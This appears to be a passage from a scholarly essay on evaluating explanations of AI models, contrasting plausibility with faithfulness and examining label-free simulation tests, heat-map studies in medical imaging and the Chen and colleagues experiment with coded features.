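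A story may also hold people's attention. Kuhl and colleagues contrast their results with a 2009 experiment by Lim and colleagues, in which participants explored how features called A, B and C affected an output called a or b. What-if explanations gave them no advantage over a control group. Kuhl and colleagues suspect that the lack of an engaging story was one reason. However, Lim's participants also read all the explanations before taking the test, whereas the zoo's players could try out each piece of feedback in the next round. Since the experiments differ in both respects, comparing them can't show how much the story contributed.

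The difference between coded and fictional features matters most for plausibility. Pinto and Paquette's codes stand for real student behaviour, so each pattern is either sensible or absurd, but participants can't tell which because the codes hide what it describes. The shubs' diet is neither sensible nor absurd, because shubs are fictional and no fact about them could make five leaves of plant 2 a strange thing to feed them. Telling the players more about the plants would only extend the fiction.

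Researchers still use both approaches, and some hide only part of the vocabulary. In the user study in *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025), participants learned about five bird species labelled "Bird A" to "Bird E". The real names could have given away the answer, because a name like "black and white warbler" describes the bird. They could also have confused participants who did not know a word like "tanager". The study kept the ordinary words for body parts, which participants needed to describe what they saw, and let them look at an illustration of the main parts at any time.

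Two 2026 studies discussed earlier, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* and *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, also keep domain knowledge out of their tasks. The participant in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* is a language model whose training text covers medicine, finance and most other subjects, so prior knowledge is no less of a confounder than it is with human participants.

### When the missing plausibility is a fault

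Narayanan, Lage and their colleagues set out to learn which properties of an explanation make it slow or tiring to use. Kuhl and colleagues asked whether counterfactual explanations help novices learn from an unfamiliar system. None of these studies can show whether an explanation is plausible, but this isn't a defect, because they were designed to answer other questions. Lage and colleagues describe help with real-world tasks as "the ultimate goal" and present their experiments as a step towards it.

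The objection does apply to anyone who draws a broader conclusion from such results. A hospital that chose the explanation with the fewest new concepts would have some evidence that its doctors could read it quickly, but none that they would agree with it or catch a rule like the one about asthma. The hospital relies on its doctors' prior knowledge, which the experimenter had good reason to exclude, to catch such errors.

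Pinto and Paquette's questionnaire is a harder case because it concerns a real model, but prior knowledge would still have been a good reason to remove the feature names. If the names had been shown, participants who knew the research on gaming could often have recognised a gaming clip without consulting the patterns. Asking them which pattern matched would have reduced this problem, since they couldn't have answered from general knowledge of students.

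The codes also strengthen Pinto and Paquette's claim that correct answers are evidence of faithfulness. That claim holds only if participants got their answers from the patterns, and with codes in place of names they had almost no other source. Pinto and Paquette could still have learned something about plausibility by revealing the names after the last question and asking participants which patterns surprised them.

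## The case against judging explanations by plausibility

Pinto and Paquette treat the loss of plausibility as a serious limitation of their questionnaire. Other researchers think plausibility is a poor standard for explanations of AI systems. If they are right, a test without feature names loses little by ignoring plausibility.

### Why plausibility is not evidence of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately, because an explanation can have either property without the other. A program trained to imitate human explanations will probably produce convincing ones, but nothing in its training ensures that they reflect how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" if a judge reads it next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes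 that it reflects the model's reasoning.

They conclude that a test of faithfulness shouldn't ask people how good an explanation is. People can't tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, since they wouldn't need an explanation if they understood the model. They can only compare it with what they expect, so their ratings measure plausibility. Reference explanations from human annotators have the same weakness. When a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation should show the reasoning behind the mistake, which may be very different from the reasoning of a person who got the answer right.

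Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that explains a model by highlighting parts of its input. The program highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing, so they would trust the model more often when it was right. Their decisions would improve even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

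Forward simulation avoids part of this problem because participants apply the explanation instead of rating it. Jacovi and Goldberg mention the task as a way to check whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. Replacing feature labels with codes helps here, since participants can't rely on what they already know.

### What people infer from a plausible explanation

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, go further and reject plausibility as a goal for explanations. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) They expanded the argument in 2024 under the title *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*

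Many of their examples come from medical imaging, where an explanation is usually a heat map that colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the prediction. Researchers often measure a heat map's plausibility by comparing it with an area an expert has outlined. One common measure divides the area the two share by the total area they cover together. If the expert outlined 100 pixels and the heat map highlights 80, of which 60 lie inside the outline, the score is 60/120, or 0.5.

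The argument begins with explanations between people. Suppose a radiologist says a brain tumour is high-grade because it shows up brightly after an injection of contrast dye. A colleague who finds this reason sensible will normally infer that the radiologist reached her conclusion this way and that the conclusion is probably right. Jin and colleagues call the first inference the truthfulness assumption and the second the validity assumption.

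Neither assumption reliably holds for machines. The program that draws the heat map is often separate from the model, and Jin and colleagues cite several evaluations in which such programs misrepresented the model's decision process. The validity assumption failed in their earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, where they found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions.

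Plausibility can also make people think they understand a model when they have supplied the reasoning themselves. A heat map over a tumour shows a doctor only a region and a prediction. She adds that the region is bright and that brightness is a sign of a high-grade tumour. The model might have used something else in the same region, such as tissue texture, but she has little reason to consider this because her own reasoning already connects the region with the prediction.

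When Jin and colleagues tested heat maps on neurosurgeons, the doctors preferred maps that missed some important areas to maps that included areas they considered irrelevant. The extra areas confused them. A developer who optimised the maps for plausibility would avoid this confusion by leaving those areas out, even if the model had relied on them.

### Trust in one prediction and trust in the system

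Jin and colleagues distinguish a user's trust in a single prediction from trust in the system as a whole, and they expect a plausible explanation to raise the first kind. They support this with data from 35 neurosurgeons who each graded tumours on 25 brain scans. For each scan, the doctors gave a first opinion, saw the model's grade and heat map, and gave a final grade. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.5 for the 649 final grades that agreed with the model and 3.8 for the 95 that did not. Jin and colleagues still found an effect after adjusting for how easy each scan was.

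The data do not show whether doctors found the heat map sensible before or after they agreed with the model's grade. A doctor who had already chosen the same grade as the model would probably find its heat map more sensible, and would also agree with the model at the end. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate doctors who accepted the model's grade from doctors who arrived at the same grade on their own.

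Trust in the system may fall later, when users discover that its mistakes come with equally sensible explanations. Before that happens, they may follow the model into errors. Jin and colleagues prove that in this situation a doctor and a model together can't be more accurate than the better of the two is alone. In their simplified setup, the doctor either accepts the model's answer or relies on her own judgement. If she accepts a share a of the answers, and the plausibility that persuades her is unrelated to whether the model is right, then

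team accuracy = a × (model's accuracy) + (1 − a) × (doctor's accuracy)

The team's accuracy is a weighted average of the model's accuracy and the doctor's, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, the doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, and she accepts 70 per cent of the model's answers, the team is right 87 per cent of the time. If she accepts every answer, the team is right 90 per cent of the time, the same as the model without an explanation or a doctor.

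The result changes if explanations of wrong answers tend to seem implausible. Suppose she accepts 95 per cent of the model's correct answers but only 30 per cent of its incorrect ones, and is still right 80 per cent of the time when she overrules it. The team's accuracy is then about 95 per cent. Plausibility helps her only because it now varies with whether the answer is correct.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations from a language model made participants rely more on its predictions, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Average accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and participants who saw persuasive explanations were less likely to outperform the AI than those who saw a neutral explanation or only the prediction.

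*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better outcome on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5 per cent of its correct answers and recovered from 27.5 per cent of its errors. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 per cent, though participants still failed to correct more than half of the errors. They rated these explanations more favourably than the other kinds of help in the experiment, so people can like an explanation and still use it to find mistakes. This may be easier on the LSAT, because a reader can compare each step of an argument with the text of the question.

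### Four combinations

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. The program wrongly classifies the review as negative. Most people would assume the word "disappointed" caused the error, but the program has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews.

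The table adds a second program, which makes the same mistake but did rely on "disappointed". Each explanation highlights a single word.

| | Explanation highlights "disappointed" | Explanation highlights "Iran" |
|---|---|---|
| **Program relied on "disappointed"** | Faithful and plausible. The user learns that the program made an understandable mistake. | Unfaithful and implausible. The user suspects a prejudice that the program doesn't have. |
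| **Program relied on "Iran"** | Unfaithful and plausible. The user sees an understandable mistake and misses the prejudice. | Faithful and implausible. The user discovers the prejudice. |

A *faithful and plausible* explanation shows the user that the program works roughly as expected, but not that its output is correct. In this example the output is wrong. If the user can see that the review is positive, the explanation also points to the likely remedy, which is to give the program more examples of mild disappointment in favourable reviews.

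An *unfaithful but plausible* explanation does the most harm, because the user has no reason to investigate. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation can deceive users about the model's rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg show how training could produce this kind of explanation. People rarely give a prejudice as their reason for a judgement, so a program that learns to highlight the words people highlight will learn not to highlight "Iran", even when that word decides the outcome.

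A faithful but implausible explanation is often the most informative kind. It may expose a fault, such as the prejudice against films about Iran, or a pattern that would be dangerous to act on, such as the asthma rule. But the user's expectations may also be wrong. Jin and colleagues consider a heat map that highlights healthy tissue outside a tumour. The model might have found a real connection that doctors don't yet know about, just as a pattern of gaming could be valid even though an expert had never listed it. The user can't tell a fault from a discovery just because an explanation is strange. She would need to look for the pattern in new data or find out what could have caused it.

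An *unfaithful and implausible* explanation looks exactly the same to a user as a faithful and implausible one, but the problem is in the explanation program, so she may search the model for a fault that isn't there.

The user sees which word is highlighted but not which word the program relied on. Whether the highlighted word is "disappointed" or "Iran", either row of the table could apply. She therefore needs a separate test of faithfulness before she can conclude anything about the model from the plausibility of its explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will be completely faithful and want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees. Her conclusion about the model can then be only as certain as the result of that test.

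The table also shows the problem with using plausibility as a measure of quality. Both explanations in the left column would score high and both in the right column low, so the explanation that hides the prejudice would rank above the one that reveals it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly argues that metrics comparing explanations with human knowledge unfairly penalise a faithful explanation when the model relies on something no person would think of.

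### Measuring plausibility and rewarding it

A good reply to this objection is that a researcher can ask whether people find an explanation plausible in order to learn about the model, without scoring the explanation higher if they do. Similarly, an inspector who records how many bridges have cracks does not encourage engineers to paint over them.

Jin and colleagues' own analysis supports this distinction. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there. A strange object seen through a reliable telescope is evidence about the sky, and a lens that made every object look familiar would be useless to an astronomer. They also point out that plausibility depends on both the model and the explanation method, so either could cause a low score. If the method has already passed a faithfulness test, the model is the more likely cause.

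A made-up example shows how rewarding plausibility destroys this information. Suppose a hospital puts the odds that a model has a serious fault at one to four. With a faithful explanation method, reviewers find something implausible in 60 per cent of faulty models and 10 per cent of sound ones. An implausible finding is six times as likely if the model is faulty, so it raises the odds to three to two. The developers then train the explanation program to produce what reviewers expect, without changing the models. Reviewers now find something implausible in 2 per cent of models, faulty or sound. An implausible finding therefore leaves the odds at one to four, and reviewers learn as little about the model as Pinto and Paquette's participants could learn from codes.

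Choosing among existing explanation methods can have a similar effect. Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods on models that graded brain tumours. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced a larger share of misleading explanations, meaning plausible explanations of predictions that were probably wrong. This is not very surprising, because the models and their errors were the same for every method, so a method that makes all explanations look more plausible also does so for explanations of errors. The methods also differed in faithfulness, and Jin and colleagues say more extensive experiments are needed to find out whether the pattern holds among faithful methods.

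What higher plausibility means depends on which part of the system developers optimise. If they train the model and keep the explanation method fixed, it may mean that the model has learned to rely on the tumour instead of an irrelevant mark on the scan. Jin and colleagues accept that this can improve the model's predictions, but they object to crediting the explanation method. In the 2023 version, they also warn that forcing a model to reason like a person may make it somewhat less accurate.

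They even keep plausibility as an intermediate measurement. To find out whether explanations help users catch errors, they propose correlating plausibility with the correctness of the model's decisions. To find out whether explanations expose biases, they would compare plausibility with known biases. In an earlier study of 16 methods for explaining a tumour-grading model, they found correlations of only 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the probability the model gave to the correct grade. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a similar standard for language models, whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

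In their paper on film reviews, Jacovi and Goldberg call it "an ethical issue" when developers pursue plausibility, because the user wants to understand the decision and has not asked to be persuaded. But they also leave room for users to judge plausibility themselves. Once users understand the steps that led to a decision, they can compare them with what they know and decide whether the steps are plausible.

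### How much of the objection survives

In practice, it is hard to measure plausibility without also rewarding it. Once researchers publish plausibility scores for several methods, developers have a reason to choose the method with the highest score. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, measures how well heat maps overlap with the true location of a lesion and recommends making sure that explanations "align with human ground truth". Poor overlap is worth knowing about, but the recommendation treats it as a defect of the explanation, when the model may have used the wrong part of the image. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, includes plausibility among the properties that explanations should have, partly because it makes people more willing to accept them. Jin and colleagues' objection applies fully here, because greater acceptance is an improvement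 only if the explanation deserves it.

Other recent work uses plausibility more cautiously. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes how to train language models to give explanations that match the basis of their decisions. The researchers tested this match computationally and used human ratings only to check that training had not made the explanations worse. Three annotators rated 80 explanations on a three-point scale, averaging 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. The ratings were enough for that check, but they could hardly have shown which explanations were faithful, because both averages were so close to the maximum.

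Such high ratings are common when language models explain their own answers. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, report that people often find these explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong. They also criticise how researchers collect the ratings. A layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because it contains technical terms, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Averaging their ratings would hide the doctor's objection. Even experts may explain the same decision differently, so if a model's explanation differs from one person's, that is weak evidence that the model's is faulty.

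Some researchers would defend plausibility as a goal. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that users may gain more from an explanation that makes sense in their situation than from exhaustive detail about an algorithm, and reports that users never asked how the algorithm worked. This is a reasonable case for leaving out detail, but a short explanation can still be faithful. The paper also acknowledges that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful to the model or factually true. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

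Replacing feature labels with codes does little harm when researchers are comparing explanation methods on the same model, since they should not prefer the method whose output looks most sensible anyway. The loss is much greater when they are deciding whether to use the model, because implausible patterns are among the few signs of a fault that a reader could notice before the model fails.

The objection counts against Pinto and Paquette's view that an explanation has to be plausible to be useful. An explanation that highlights "Iran" is implausible, but it shows the developers what to fix. Pinto and Paquette's complaint about codes is still valid, because the developers could not have noticed the problem if the highlighted word had appeared as v31.

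## Does understanding require plausibility, or come before it?

Pinto and Paquette hold that people cannot properly understand an implausible explanation, so a useful explanation has to be plausible. Other researchers argue that people must understand an explanation before they can judge whether it is plausible. On this view, participants who do well on a label-free test have completed the first step towards judging plausibility. But if Pinto and Paquette are right, a test that hides what the features mean can't fully measure understanding either.

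### Two orderings

In Pinto and Paquette's framework, a useful explanation must be faithful and intelligible. A faithful explanation must also be stable, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations, and an intelligible explanation must also be plausible. They justify the link between intelligibility and plausibility only briefly, saying that plausibility "is important to sensemaking". Their 2025 paper repeats the requirement without adding to the argument. In 2024, they believed they were the first to arrange such criteria in a hierarchy.

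Five years earlier, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) presented a hierarchy with a different order. The paper covers models made of if-then rules. These rules are also the explanation, so the hierarchy does not need a separate level for faithfulness.

They distinguish three aspects of interpretability. The syntactic aspect is whether a user can comprehend what the model encodes, as a reader grasps a definition in a textbook. The epistemic aspect is how closely the model agrees with existing knowledge about the subject, and the pragmatic aspect is whether it serves its intended purpose. They give each aspect a main term and a definition that compares two models.

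| Aspect | Term | One model has more of it than another if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Comprehensibility | people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases drawn at random |
| Epistemic | Justifiability | it violates fewer constraints that come from the user's prior knowledge |
| Pragmatic | Plausibility | a user is more likely to accept it |

Users have to understand a model before they can check it against what they know, and Fürnkranz and colleagues think users will not accept a model that fails this check.

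"Plausibility" has a different meaning in each framework. Pinto and Paquette use it for agreement with human intuition, which is close to justifiability in the table. Fürnkranz and colleagues use it for acceptance by the user, though they are not entirely consistent, since they call it epistemic when they discuss justifiability and pragmatic when they define it. The frameworks therefore differ over comprehensibility and justifiability. Pinto and Paquette list "comprehensibility" as another name for intelligibility, so they seem to require agreement with prior knowledge for something that Fürnkranz and colleagues place before that agreement.

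### The temperature on odd-numbered days

Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days. Anyone who can tell odd numbers from even ones can use it to predict that the temperature will rise on 7 March and fall on 8 March. A forecaster's model that combined air pressure, humidity and wind would be much harder to work through by hand, so people would make more mistakes with it. By the first definition, the calendar rule is more comprehensible.

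The rule is also absurd, because dates are only a way of counting days, and calendars differ. The day that is 14 January in most of the world is 1 January in the Julian calendar, so the rule predicts both a fall and a rise for the same day. It also predicts two rises in a row whenever a month has 31 days, because the 31st and the 1st are both odd. People can see that the weather doesn't work like this without studying meteorology. The model has high syntactic interpretability and low epistemic interpretability.

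If codes replaced the feature labels, participants could not tell whether a rule was absurd. In the rule "if v01 is 1, the temperature rises; if v01 is 0, it falls", v01 might stand for an odd date or for the arrival of a warm front. The two models would be equally comprehensible under the first definition, and participants could not apply the second definition at all.

The second definition counts the constraints a model violates. Suppose a doctor requires that a model of pneumonia risk not lower the predicted risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The model that Caruana and colleagues built violates all three constraints. If they removed its asthma term, it would violate only two and so be more justifiable. But a doctor who knew why these patients had died less often might not impose the constraints on a model that only describes past outcomes, so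 justifiability depends on the reader. A simple count also treats all violations alike, although some do more harm than others. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a distinction from earlier work between hard constraints, which a model has to satisfy, and soft ones, which it should satisfy as far as possible.

A model can pass both tests and still not satisfy its users. The prediction that tomorrow's temperature will be about the same as today's is simple and agrees with experience, but it is a poor explanation for a weather forecast. Whether an explanation satisfies people also depends on what they want to know. In another of Fürnkranz and colleagues' examples, a doctor might explain an infection by the patient's medical condition, while the patient wants to know which of her habits led to it.

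Fürnkranz and colleagues also compare rules that predict the quality of life in a city. Users gave high ratings to a rule that predicts a high quality of life if the city has hosted the Summer Olympics. They gave low ratings to a rule that requires at least one music record made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations based there. Fürnkranz and colleagues regard both rules as easy to apply and consistent with what people know, so they attribute the difference to plausibility in their sense. If codes had replaced the feature names, users would have had little basis for their ratings except the length of the rules.

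### Understanding an absurd explanation

Pinto and Paquette's example of an implausible explanation is hard to fit into their ordering. They call an explanation "nonsensical" if the model rates a student as disengaged because the student did well on a problem. A teacher would agree, but only because she knows what doing well and being disengaged mean, and can see that the model has connected them the wrong way round.

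If the explanation were "the student is disengaged because filter 41 reached 0.93", she could not call it implausible, because she would not know what it claimed about the student. The explanation about doing well is wrong, but she understands it. If implausible explanations were always unintelligible, she would not understand either one.

The problem becomes more serious because Pinto and Paquette regard a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a fault in the model. To use this evidence, a developer must work out what the explanation means and notice that it conflicts with what they know. A developer who does this has understood and used the explanation, yet on a strict reading of the framework it was neither intelligible nor useful.

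Pinto and colleagues follow the opposite order. They measure interpretability with the simulation tasks and leave the question of whether the patterns are "nonsensical" to a later interview with an expert on gaming, who was to explain aloud why each pattern did or did not make sense. According to the abstract of Pinto's dissertation, the expert confirmed that most of the patterns were valid signs of gaming. The expert presumably rejected or doubted the others, and would have had to understand them to do so. This suggests that a pattern can be understood without being plausible.

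Pinto and Paquette come close to this objection when they discuss the other half of their hierarchy, the rule that faithful explanations must be stable. They concede that the hierarchy's structure may need more scrutiny, because a badly overfitted model, which has learned accidental details of its training data, might have faithful explanations that are not very stable. They also suggest that overfitting causes explanations to be faithful but implausible, so the same model could also be an exception to the rule about plausibility. For example, it might have learned the calendar rule from a few weeks of unusual weather, and a reader would understand that rule at once.

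One possible defence is that plausibility is a matter of degree. Pinto and Paquette say a useful explanation has to be intelligible and faithful beyond "a minimum threshold", and they could set a similar threshold for plausibility. A slightly surprising explanation would then still count as intelligible, but the most absurd ones would not, even though they are often the easiest to recognise as signs of a fault. The asthma rule, for example, contradicts medical knowledge outright, yet any doctor can understand it in a few seconds.

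Another defence is that plausibility helps people understand, even if they can manage without it. This is probably true, because people use their expectations to check their reading. A doctor who sees the risk fall for patients with asthma may wonder whether she has read the graph upside down, but she would have no such doubt about a graph that showed the risk rising with age. This would justify saying that plausible explanations are easier to understand, but not that people can't understand implausible ones. Researchers could test whether plausibility helps by giving people sensible and absurd explanations with the same logical structure and readable names, and checking whether they apply the absurd ones more slowly or less accurately.

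### Applying an explanation and seeing why it holds

The two orderings are easier to reconcile if "intelligibility" covers two kinds of understanding. One is being able to apply an explanation, as anyone can with the calendar rule. The other is seeing why it holds, which nobody can do with the calendar rule because there is no reason for the date to affect the temperature.

Fürnkranz and colleagues draw on a similar distinction by Gall, who uses "interpretability" for grasping the mechanics of a process and "explainability" for a deeper understanding of why it works as it does. They add that explainability requires people to relate the process to what they already know, so they place it with the epistemic aspect.

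If intelligibility means being able to apply an explanation, Fürnkranz and colleagues are right to put it before plausibility, because people can learn to apply a rule whether or not it agrees with what they already know. If it means seeing why the explanation holds, Pinto and Paquette's requirement of plausibility makes more sense. It would be odd for a teacher to say that she saw why a pattern indicated gaming but found the pattern absurd.

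Even then, understanding can come before plausibility, so "prerequisite" is not quite the right word. A doctor who first reads the asthma rule finds it implausible, so she looks for a reason. She remembers how hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia and sees why the pattern is in the data. She is no longer surprised that the model learned the rule, although she would still object to using it to decide whom to admit. The explanation became plausible to her, at least as a description of past patients, when she understood it in the deeper sense.

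People can also wrongly believe they see why an explanation holds, like Jin and colleagues' doctor, who supplied her own medical reason for a highlighted area on a brain scan. Measuring the deeper kind of understanding therefore requires checking whether people's reasons are correct, not just asking whether an explanation makes sense to them.

Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues that suggests a task between the two kinds of understanding. It measured whether participants could apply a learned concept to new problems and whether they could give it a meaningful name. People need only the mechanics of a concept to apply it, but to name it they must recognise it as something they know. Fürnkranz and colleagues accordingly say that the experiment also captures some epistemic aspects.

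The same task could use the gaming patterns. With feature labels, a participant might name one pattern "looking for the answer in the hints, then guessing". A participant who saw only codes could apply that pattern perfectly but have no better name for it than "v01 and v02, then v03".

The distinction may also give Pinto and Paquette some of the vocabulary they said they lacked for describing what a simplified task fails to measure. In Fürnkranz and colleagues' terms, a questionnaire with codes measures comprehensibility but not justifiability or acceptance. The extra criterion that Pinto and Paquette suggested, an explanation's fidelity to its intended context, seems closest to the pragmatic aspect, because it concerns particular users and what they want to do. This criterion would cover the teacher who understands a pattern and agrees with it but has no use for it, though not the participant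 who can't tell that a pattern is absurd. The framework would therefore still need a separate term for being able to apply an explanation.

### What a label-free score means under each ordering

Participants in a label-free test would score just as well if the codes stood for features that made the patterns absurd, so a high score does not show that an explanation is plausible. Therefore, either a high score does not show that an explanation is intelligible, or an intelligible explanation can be implausible, which Pinto and Paquette's ordering rules out.

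Pinto and Paquette keep their ordering and weaken the claim about the score, saying that the questionnaire shows little more than surface-level understanding. Their later statements are less cautious. In 2025, they wrote that simulation tasks capture "many aspects of intelligibility", and in the abstract of his dissertation, Pinto calls the explanations intelligible without that qualification. If his participants saw only codes, this claim is too strong under the ordering he and Paquette proposed.

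Under Fürnkranz and colleagues' ordering, researchers can report a high score without this difficulty. The score shows that the explanation is comprehensible, but researchers still have to find out whether it agrees with what people know and whether users accept it. A low score would matter more, because people who can't work out what a pattern requires can't compare it with their knowledge of students either. Researchers would then do better to simplify the patterns before asking an expert to judge them.

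A difficulty remains even if researchers want to measure only comprehensibility. Fürnkranz and colleagues define it by the mistakes people make on cases drawn at random, which works badly when one answer is much more common than the other. The precision and recall that Pinto and Paquette report for their later network imply that it identifies only about 8 per cent of clips as gaming. A participant who ignored the patterns and always answered "not gaming" would be right about 92 per cent of the time. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a more even mixture of clips, or by also asking which pattern matches, as the questionnaire does for clips that participants identify as gaming.

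The other difficulty is that participants might score low only because they mix up the codes. The argument that comprehension comes first is about the explanation that users will eventually read, which has feature names. Researchers who gave up on a pattern because of low scores might therefore be rejecting an explanation that teachers could easily follow. To find out, they would have to test the same pattern with and without its names.

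## What changes when names are removed or lose their meaning

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment of roughly this kind, in which one group of people saw an AI's predictions and explanations with named features, and another group saw the same predictions with the features renamed A and B. The paper also presents a theory about what explanations can teach people who know nothing about the subject, and this theory matters at least as much for label-free tests as the experiment's results.

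### What an explanation can teach without prior knowledge

Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies that measured how well explanations help people, and found that every measure tested whether people understood the task, understood the model, or could spot the model's errors. In the pneumonia example, a doctor understands the task if she knows which patients will die, and understands the model if she knows what it will predict for a patient. Forward and counterfactual simulation measure only her understanding of the model.

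When a person can see a model's yes-or-no prediction, judging whether it is wrong is equivalent to finding the right answer. For example, a doctor who knows that the model wrongly predicts survival knows that the patient will die.

The theory also includes what Chen and colleagues call task-specific intuitions, meaning whatever a person knows or believes about the subject, correctly or not. One of their examples is the belief that older people are less likely to reoffend. General abilities, such as telling colours apart on a chart, are not included.

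They prove that an explanation can still help readers who have no such intuitions work out the model's prediction when it is hidden. They also prove that when the prediction is visible, an explanation can't help these readers spot errors or find the right answer any better than the prediction alone would.

The second proof is short. Let X be the case, g the model, E the explanation and Y the right answer. A program produces E from g and X without consulting Y, so

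P(Y | X, g, E) = P(Y | X, g)

The explanation contains no information about the right answer beyond what is already in the model and the case. Chen and colleagues also assume that the model's prediction is the best one it could make from that information. A reader who knows nothing about the subject therefore can't do better than accept every prediction.

They illustrate this with an alien who doesn't understand human language. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article that the model has classified as sports. The alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with sports, but can't tell whether that connection makes sense, because the word is as uninformative to the alien as v31.

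Feature names can help a doctor correct a model's mistakes. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions for 100 patients and gets 80 right. Ten of the explanations cite asthma as the main reason for predicting a low risk, and eight of those ten predictions are wrong. A doctor who distrusts this reason overrules the model on all ten, which corrects eight predictions and makes two wrong, so she gets 86 right. A reader who sees only the code v07 in place of asthma has no reason to treat those ten explanations differently from the other ninety. If he accepts every prediction, he gets 80 right.

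Someone who sees only the code v07 could do as well as the doctor if told how often the model is right when it relies on that feature. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this information to explanations, and it would work equally well with codes. But somebody would first have to compare the model's predictions with what happened to the patients, whereas the doctor can object before any patient has come to harm.

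According to Chen and colleagues, people's intuitions can reveal that a feature shouldn't matter or that it matters in the wrong direction. The asthma rule is an error of the second kind.

An explanation can also teach people something new about the subject. Chen and colleagues mention a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, which seems odd at first. The fakes in the data came from paid writers describing hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who sees the word might work out this theory and use it to judge other reviews, but nobody could work it out if the word were replaced with a label like v31.

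Both results support Pinto and Paquette's view of their own questionnaire, because people who see only codes can show that they understand the model but not that they would notice its mistakes.

### Feature A and feature B

In the experiment, participants guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they saw a profile giving education and age, a prediction presented as an AI's, and an explanation highlighting the feature the AI had supposedly used. Chen and colleagues wrote the predictions and explanations themselves, without a real AI, to control how well these fitted people's beliefs.

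They assumed that most people think education affects income more than age does, and that income rises with both. Every profile combined a high value for one feature with a low value for the other. Half described someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree, and the rest described someone aged 46 to 49 with only a middle school education.

The participants were 242 adults in the United States.Group sizes were uneven, with 136 people seeing feature names and 106 seeing codes. The coded group saw a master's degree as "feature A: 0.85" and an age of 25 as "feature B: 0.13". Each person judged eight profiles.

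The coded group agreed with the AI 70.64 per cent of the time, compared with 54.32 per cent for the group with names. Chen and colleagues conclude that people without strong intuitions tend to rely on the AI.

An appendix to the paper almost certainly prints standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied, where the coded group's average agreement should be. It lists agreement of between 39 and 49 per cent for each of the eight profiles, which would contradict this result by putting the coded group below the other one. Each figure matches, to the last digit, the standard deviation that 106 yes-or-no answers would have for some whole number of agreements. Those whole numbers add up to 599 agreements in 848 answers, or 70.64 per cent.

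This makes it possible to recover the coded group's agreement for each kind of profile. The table describes young graduates, but its figures also include the matching profiles of older people with little schooling, for whom everything is reversed. The names column covers the 70 participants who held both assumed beliefs.

| What the AI says about a young graduate | Agreement with names | Agreement with codes (recalculated) |
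|---|---|---|
| High income, because of education | 91% | 75% |
| Low income, because of age | 25% | 80% |
| Low income, because of education | 22% | 65% |
| High income, because of age | 84% | 63% |

Participants who saw names agreed with the AI more often than the coded group when its prediction followed the person's education, and far less often when it didn't. Their overall agreement was lower because half of the predictions went against education, so names did not simply make people more sceptical. If more of the predictions had followed education, participants who saw names might well have agreed more often overall than the coded group. The comparison is rough because the column for names includes only people with particular beliefs.

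Most of the difference came from the predictions, not the explanations. Anyone who reads that a young graduate has a low income can disagree without looking at the reason. Chen and colleagues recognise this and point out that only the first and last rows can isolate the effect of the explanation, because they share the same predictions. Agreement fell from 91 to 84 per cent when the explanation cited age. The drop is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but amounts to ten answers out of 140.

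This small effect is the experiment's best evidence about plausibility. Participants never said whether an explanation made sense, but they could reject the prediction if it didn't. Their objections could therefore affect their answers, unlike in forward simulation.

The recalculated figures also show that the coded group agreed more often when the highlighted number and the predicted income were both high or both low (78 per cent of the time) than when one was high and the other low (64 per cent). It made little difference whether the explanation highlighted feature A or feature B. Participants apparently had no view about which feature should matter, but still expected a high number to go with a high income. A label-free task with numerical features may therefore be slightly easier if the model's scores rise with its inputs.

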